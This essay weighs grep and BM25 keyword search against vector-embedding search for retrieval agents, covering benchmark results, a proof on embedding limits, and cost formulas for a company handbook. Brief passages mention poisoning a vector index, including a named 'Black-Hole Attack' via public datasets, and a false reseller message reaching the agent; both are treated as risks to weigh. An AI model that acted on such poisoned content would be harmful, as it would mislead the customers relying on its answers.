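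This shows that BM25 can support a strong research agent, but it isn't a fair comparison with embeddings, because Hsu and colleagues chose the BM25 constants using 100 of the benchmark's own questions and never gave the new agent an embedding search. Paging through results and opening documents might have helped embedding search too. The constants also suit long web pages, so a company with 800-token chunks would need to test them first.

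Splitting documents into passages can also help BM25. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), BM25 on passages beat the neural search methods in most cases. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 57.2% using BM25 on passages, the best result in that study. The same model had scored at most 21.1% with BM25 in Chen and colleagues' tests, although the software and settings differed.

### Finding a document and using it

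Semantic search can find more of the right documents and still lead to fewer correct answers. Li and colleagues compared search tools on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The middle column shows what share of the documents containing a question's answer appeared, on average, at any point while the agent worked.

| Search tools | Documents found | Correct answers |
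|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.8% | 32% |
| Embeddings | 56.7% | 45% |
| Command line on raw files | 28.0% | 73% |

The command-line agent found half as many of these documents as the agent with embeddings, but it could search inside each one for a name or date and read the surrounding lines. When it could only use grep and open files, its accuracy fell to 61%, still well above the other two.

A larger test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern. The agent using the command line answered 80.0% of the 830 questions correctly, and the agent using embeddings answered 69.0%. The command-line agent was right on 176 questions that the embedding agent got wrong. For 142 of those, the embedding search had returned at least one document containing the answer, and for 59 it had returned every such document.

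Much of the command line's advantage therefore came from how the agent read the documents after finding them. An agent that searches with a vector index can also read documents this way. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents in addition to semantic search, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that finds documents with an index and then uses grep within them.

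### Agents write queries that suit BM25

Many embedding models are trained on full-sentence questions, but agents often search with strings of keywords. Hu and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains their results when DR Tulu, an open research agent, searched 200,000 scientific papers. The table shows its scores when each search returned ten papers.

| Search method | Finding one particular paper | Finding papers for a literature review |
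|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen embeddings | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR embeddings | 49.3% | 26.2% |

BM25 did much better when the question described one paper through exact details, such as its number of references or a figure's values. The better embedding model did slightly better on open-ended questions with several relevant papers. In one failed search, the agent was searching for a paper that used heuristics based on physics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title, and the agent then emphasized that phrase in its next queries.

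How the researchers built the index probably matters as much as the queries. They made one embedding from up to 32,000 tokens of each paper, so each embedding mixes many subjects. An index of shorter chunks might have done much better, so the 18-point gap is weak evidence of what to expect from a handbook cut into 800-token chunks.

Developers can also fix the mismatch. *AgentIR* trained an embedding model to use the agent's reasoning as well as its query. According to figures that Hsu and colleagues cite, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 48.7% with the general model to 68.1%. A company could also try telling its agent to write full questions for semantic search and keywords for grep, which is easy to test.

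### Semantic search for code

Cursor, which sells a programming agent, has tested semantic search as an addition to grep. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) reports that accuracy on questions about code was 12.5% higher on average with both tools than with grep and similar tools alone. The gain ranged from 6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model.

The effects on customers were much smaller. In a test with real users, semantic search increased the share of the agent's code that stayed in the project by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Without it, follow-up requests from dissatisfied users rose by 2.2%. Heule and colleagues point out that many requests need no search, which reduces the average effect.

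Cursor sells the product it tested, and it had trained its own embedding model on records of agents at work. The post doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a smaller benefit, with tasks taking 2% less time and no change in quality.

Programmers usually refer to a function by its exact name, so code should be an easy case for grep. Prose varies more in its wording, so semantic search could be more useful there. But a company with only a few hundred pages may benefit as little as Cursor's users with small projects.

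### Sets of documents that a vector index can't return

However well an embedding model is trained, its fixed-length vectors can't represent every possible combination of relevant documents once a collection is large enough. Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025).

Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that a search returns k documents. For every possible set of k documents, some question must score each document in the set at least g higher than any document outside it. Take two questions, q and r, that should return different sets. Some document a belongs only to the first set, and some document b only to the second. This requires:

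q · (a − b) ≥ g  and  r · (b − a) ≥ g

Here the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which equals cosine similarity for embeddings of length 1. Adding the two lines gives:

(q − r) · (a − b) ≥ 2g

The embeddings a and b have length 1, so a − b has length at most 2. This means q and r must be at least g apart. Each set therefore needs its own question, at least g away from every other.

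Now draw a ball of radius g/2 around each question. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + g/2. With d numbers in each embedding, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 2/g)^d balls. That gives a minimum length for the embeddings:

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 2/g)

For the handbook, with 15,000 chunks and a gap of 0.2, there are about 10^65 possible sets of 20 results, so d, the number of dimensions, must be at least 63. OpenAI's default of 256 is well above that. For 1,000 results from a million documents, the minimum is 3,296, close to the size of the largest embeddings in use. The formula gives only a lower limit, so an embedding with more dimensions isn't guaranteed to work.

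Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of invented people that list what each person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. BM25 was almost perfect, but the embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100.

BM25 did well partly because the questions and profiles used the same words. In a smaller version with 46 profiles, Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most embedding models, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

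The proof doesn't explain why real models do so badly. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly instead of computing them from text, 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the 46 profiles, but real models with up to 4,096 numbers per embedding still failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) also finds that the length needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the collection's size. According to *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), later studies attribute the failures on LIMIT to other causes, such as problems in training, and realistic tests show a similar gap between what embeddings could represent and what models achieve.

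Storing several embeddings for each text helps. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some collections a single embedding per text would have to be exponentially long, while a set of embeddings could stay reasonably small. A multi-embedding model did far better on LIMIT than single-embedding models, though it didn't solve the test.

In the handbook, the difficulty is most likely to arise with questions that combine subjects, such as which rules apply to both resellers and gift cards. An agent can search for each subject separately and let the reader combine the results. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles at once, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

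## When a semantic index is worth its cost

A vector index is worth having if its benefits over a year exceed what it adds in cost and risk. For the customer-service agent, the comparison is:

extra correct answers × value of each + savings on searching > embedding + storage + synchronization + migration + access control + added losses from errors and attacks

The baseline is an agent with keyword search, not one without search. A correct answer therefore counts as a benefit of the vector index only if keyword search would have missed it, and a loss counts against the index only if the index causes it. The reseller's false message would do similar damage through BM25 keyword search, so most of that loss doesn't count against the vector index.

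### What keyword search costs instead

Keyword search costs less to prepare than a semantic index but more to use, because an agent that guesses the wrong word has to search again, and each round adds results to read. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scanned financial records, lists October 2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol of $2 per million new input tokens, $0.10 per million input tokens it has already processed, and $10 per million output tokens. If an extra round returns 3,000 tokens of results, and the model writes 200 tokens and rereads 20,000 from earlier rounds, the round costs $0.006 + $0.002 + $0.002, or about one cent.

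Hard questions need many rounds. On the financial records, GPT-6.1 Sol cost an average of $0.62 per question and Gemini 4 Argon cost $2.45.

Repeated searching can multiply an agent's token use, but an agent with a vector index often searches repeatedly too. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that an agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as a fixed pipeline and took 1.5 times as long. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), repeated searching used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on one benchmark and 7.8 times as many on long financial filings. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 made only 7% more searches with BM25 than with embeddings.

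Keyword agents can also be slower for reasons unrelated to search. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained a small model to search 14 GB of Wikipedia text with grep. The model took 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 4.8 and 6.1 seconds for two agents that used embedding models. Its searches took only 0.07 seconds of that, and most of the difference came from its longer reasoning.

### The handbook in numbers

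*The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) lists OpenAI's small and large embedding models at $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens. OpenAI's product page for text-embedding-3-large gives the same prices, though a company should check them before budgeting. Each handbook page comes to about 1,200 tokens, including the overlap between chunks. The table compares the handbook with a collection of 100 million similar pages.

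| | 10,000 pages | 100 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to embed | 12 million | 120 billion |
| Embedding everything once | $0.24–$1.56 | $2,400–$15,600 |
| Embedding everything weekly for a year | $12–$81 | $125,000–$811,000 |
| Space for embeddings of 1,536 numbers | 0.09 GB | 920 GB |
| One grep through all the text | 0.01 seconds | 100 seconds |

The last row assumes the speed that *GrepSeek* measured for a single process, 5.4 seconds for 14 GB.

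The embedding fee for the handbook is trivial, and a company can avoid it by running a small model on its own computer. OpenMC, an open-source physics program, offers its developers a local index of its code and documentation that builds in about five minutes on ten processor cores. Using an index's results costs much more than building the index. *EpiLens* (2026), a system for classifying epidemiology papers, embedded about 14 million tokens for its index, close to the handbook's total. Each pass in which a language model classified the papers used about 45 million tokens, at a much higher price per token.

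Upkeep costs more than embedding. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours a year on missed notifications, permissions and tests of new embedding models. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000, about 50 times the highest bill for weekly embedding.

The remaining cost is wrong answers. Let g be the share of questions that semantic search rescues, meaning that the agent would have failed with keyword search alone. The index pays for itself if:

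g > (F/Q − s + e × W) / V

F is the yearly cost of the index, Q is the number of questions a year, and s is the saving on search rounds per question. V is the value of a rescued question, e is the share of questions that get an outdated answer because the index lags, and W is the cost of each outdated answer.

Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions a day and semantic search saves one round on a fifth of them, so s is $0.002. A rescued question saves $5 of staff time. An outdated answer costs $20, because an employee has to correct it and the company may have to honour it. If questions are spread evenly over the pages, a weekly rebuild makes e about 3.7%, based on the handbook's usual rate of change and Mansoor and colleagues' estimate of how many changes matter.

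| How the agent uses the index | Outdated answers | Questions it must rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Reads stored chunks, weekly rebuild | 3.7% | 15% |
| Reads stored chunks, daily rebuild | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Finds the page, then reads the live file | About 0% | 0.2% |

The dollar values are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio between them. If an outdated answer costs no more than a missing one, the weekly figure falls from 15% to about 4%. But with any plausible values, reducing index lag matters far more for the handbook than choosing a cheaper embedding model.

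### A collection of 100 million pages

At 100 million pages, embedding is a significant expense, though the company can avoid full weekly rebuilds by embedding only the changes. If each page changes every 30 days and each edit affects two chunks, this costs $39,000 to $253,000 a year. That adds $0.11 to $0.69 to each question at 1,000 questions a day, or less than a cent at 100,000 a day. Changing the embedding model, a small job for the handbook, needs its own budget and tests at this size.

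Plain grep also becomes impractical. By *GrepSeek*'s measurements, splitting each scan among 32 processes would cut it from 100 seconds to about 14, if all the text fits in memory. An agent that scans the collection 30 times to answer a question would still wait about seven minutes.

Searching every document directly can be slow and expensive even in a collection of 100,000 documents. In *Dr-DCI* (2026), an agent that ran its commands directly on the BrowseComp-Plus collection, which is that size, took an average of 52 minutes per question and cost $88 for all 830 questions. A second agent used a search index to copy promising documents into a working folder, then searched that folder with grep. It took 2.4 minutes per question, cost $35 in total and answered more questions correctly. When the collection grew to 10 million documents, the second agent's cost stayed at $4 to $5 per 100 questions,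 but its accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

A low token bill can hide slow searches. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), an agent scanning raw files cost less with a million documents than with 100,000. It was spending its time waiting for commands to finish, and the number of questions it timed out on rose from 7 to 33.

An index avoids slow scans but doesn't prevent misleading matches. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) expanded the same collection to a million documents by adding long articles, which contain many chance matches. Every method lost accuracy. One that used BM25 to choose which files to search fell from 77% to 69%. Costs changed little.

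An agent can search a large collection without embeddings. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent using a word index kept its accuracy between 70% and 74% as the collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents, and its cost barely changed. The word index in *GrepSeek* added 2.8 GB to the 14 GB of text and took 21 minutes to build on CPUs. The two vector indexes took up 70 and 221 GB, and their embeddings took 3 and 62 hours to compute on a GPU.

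A company with 100 million pages therefore needs some kind of index. As with the handbook, whether to add embeddings depends on how many questions the word index misses.

### Conditions and counterexamples

Six features of a collection affect the decision, but each can point the wrong way if a company looks at it alone.

A large collection is a reason to have an index, but not necessarily a vector index. If employees look up 100 million invoices by number, a keyword index finds the right one and embeddings only add cost. A small collection can still benefit from embeddings. In 300 complaints about a noisy fan, customers might write that it hums, buzzes or sounds like a wasp, and an agent searching by keyword is unlikely to guess every description.

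Frequent changes favour searching the live files, and Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon Web Services recommend keyword tools for collections that need frequent updates. But the number of questions the agent will answer from old text before the index catches up is a better measure than the number of changes. A mailbox that receives 5,000 messages a day may be easy to index, because nobody edits the old messages and the program has to embed only the new ones. A refund page that changes once in two years might cause more harm, because customers ask about it every day.

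The main reason to pay for embeddings is to match questions with documents that use different words. If a few dozen terms cause most of the failures, though, an employee can list them in a glossary that the agent reads before searching. Embeddings are more useful when people's wording varies too much to list. The company can measure the benefit by giving the agent several hundred real customer questions, once with keyword search alone and once with both keyword and semantic search. If adding semantic search turned 15% of the questions from failures into successes, a test of 300 would easily show it. The test couldn't show whether the rate is above 0.2%, because at that rate fewer than one such question would be expected.

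The expected loss from attacks depends partly on who can write to the collection. Even if only a few managers can edit a handbook, adding a public dataset of product safety notices to the same index, with its ready-made embeddings, would expose the index to the Black-Hole Attack that Li and colleagues described.

When documents are sensitive, there is a reason to avoid extra copies, including the copy in a keyword index. But an index that checks permissions exposes less than a grep command run from an account that can read all of them.

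More questions spread the fixed cost further, but they also produce more errors. Suppose the handbook index has a weekly rebuild and rescues 5% of questions. Each question then gains an average of $0.25 from rescues and loses $0.74 to outdated answers, so every additional question adds an expected net loss of $0.49. If the expected loss per question exceeds the gain, no volume of questions can justify the index.

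### Designs between the two

An agent can use grep first and try semantic search only when grep finds nothing useful. If it needs the vector index for 10% of questions, outdated answers with weekly rebuilds fall from 3.7% to about 0.4%, and the index has to succeed where grep fails on only 1.7% of all questions to be worth its cost. The company still has to maintain the whole index. The agent may also skip semantic search when it needs it, because grep can return a plausible passage that doesn't answer the question.

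Another option is to embed only stable text from trusted authors. The company could index the handbook's explanations of how returns work, while the agent uses keyword search for prices, time limits and customer mail. The index then needs fewer updates, and attackers have fewer chances to poison it. Anthropic's engineers similarly suggest that retrieving some material in advance may suit content that changes less often, as in legal or financial work. However, embeddings can't help with paraphrased questions about the rest of the collection. Text that has been stable for years can also change suddenly, so the program still has to watch for edits.

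In the handbook example, the design with the lowest threshold uses the vector index only to find likely pages. The program then opens the current files, checks that the person asking has permission to read them, and passes their text to the reader instead of the stored chunks.

*GrepSeek* does something similar with its word index. The index narrows the search to documents that could match, and the agent's original command then runs on their full text. As long as the index covers every document, the agent gets the same output as it would from scanning the whole collection.

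Rereading the source doesn't help semantic search find a page added this morning, which the program must index first. Rereading is fast for a file on the company's own disk, which opens in milliseconds, but a hosted wiki may be slow or limit the number of requests. Rereading also doesn't help with the uncorrected FAQ or the reseller's message, which are as wrong in the original as in the index.

Instead of adding embeddings, a company can also reduce the number of tokens keyword search uses. In most systems, every search returns text, even when the agent only needs to check whether its search terms are too broad. Kim and colleagues' tool returns the number of matching documents and saves the set for later searches. For example, it might report that 60 handbook chunks contain "refund" and that only three of them also contain "reseller", and the agent would then read those three. Their agent's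 input contained an average of about 14,000 tokens of search history, compared with 30,000 for an agent using command-line tools on raw files. Accuracy fell from 74% to 62% when the tool reported only whether there were any matches, rather than how many.

### What makers of agents chose

Claude Code keeps no index of the code it works on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) gives index lag as the main reason. With thousands of engineers changing the code, an index might return a function that a team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is out of date. Searching the live files avoids this problem and the work of building and maintaining an index.

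In a post quoted by vadim-blog, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, wrote that an earlier version used a local vector database until the team found that "agentic search generally works better". He said agentic search was also simpler and avoided problems with security, privacy, staleness and reliability. These reasons correspond to several costs on the right-hand side of the inequality, but Cherny's post gives no measurements.

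Anthropic acknowledges that the approach works best when the agent already has some idea where to look. A search for a vague pattern in a billion lines of code would fill the model's input before the work began. Anthropic advises giving the agent short guide files, including a list of the main folders with a line about each. A company could do the same for its handbook at almost no cost. Even guide files can fail for projects with hundreds of thousands of folders and millions of files.

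Other makers disagree. The jxnl.co article *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025) quotes an engineer at Cline, another programming agent, who opposes embedding-based retrieval for any company that makes such agents. Cursor measured a gain from combining grep with semantic search and offers its agent both. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Kuba Rogut of the search-database company turbopuffer described embeddings as "cached compute", meaning that an index saves agents from repeating work every time they explore the same files.

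Each company's advice fits its commercial interest. Turbopuffer sells vector search, and Anthropic sells the tokens that longer searches use. Either could still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to tests than to stated preferences.

These companies were also choosing a search method for code, where exact names make grep more reliable than it is in prose. Outdated results are also easier to notice in code. If an agent calls a function that no longer exists, the program usually fails and the agent can correct itself. If it gives a customer an old refund period from a handbook, no error alerts it to the mistake. Semantic search is therefore more useful for a handbook than for code, but an outdated index also does more harm there.
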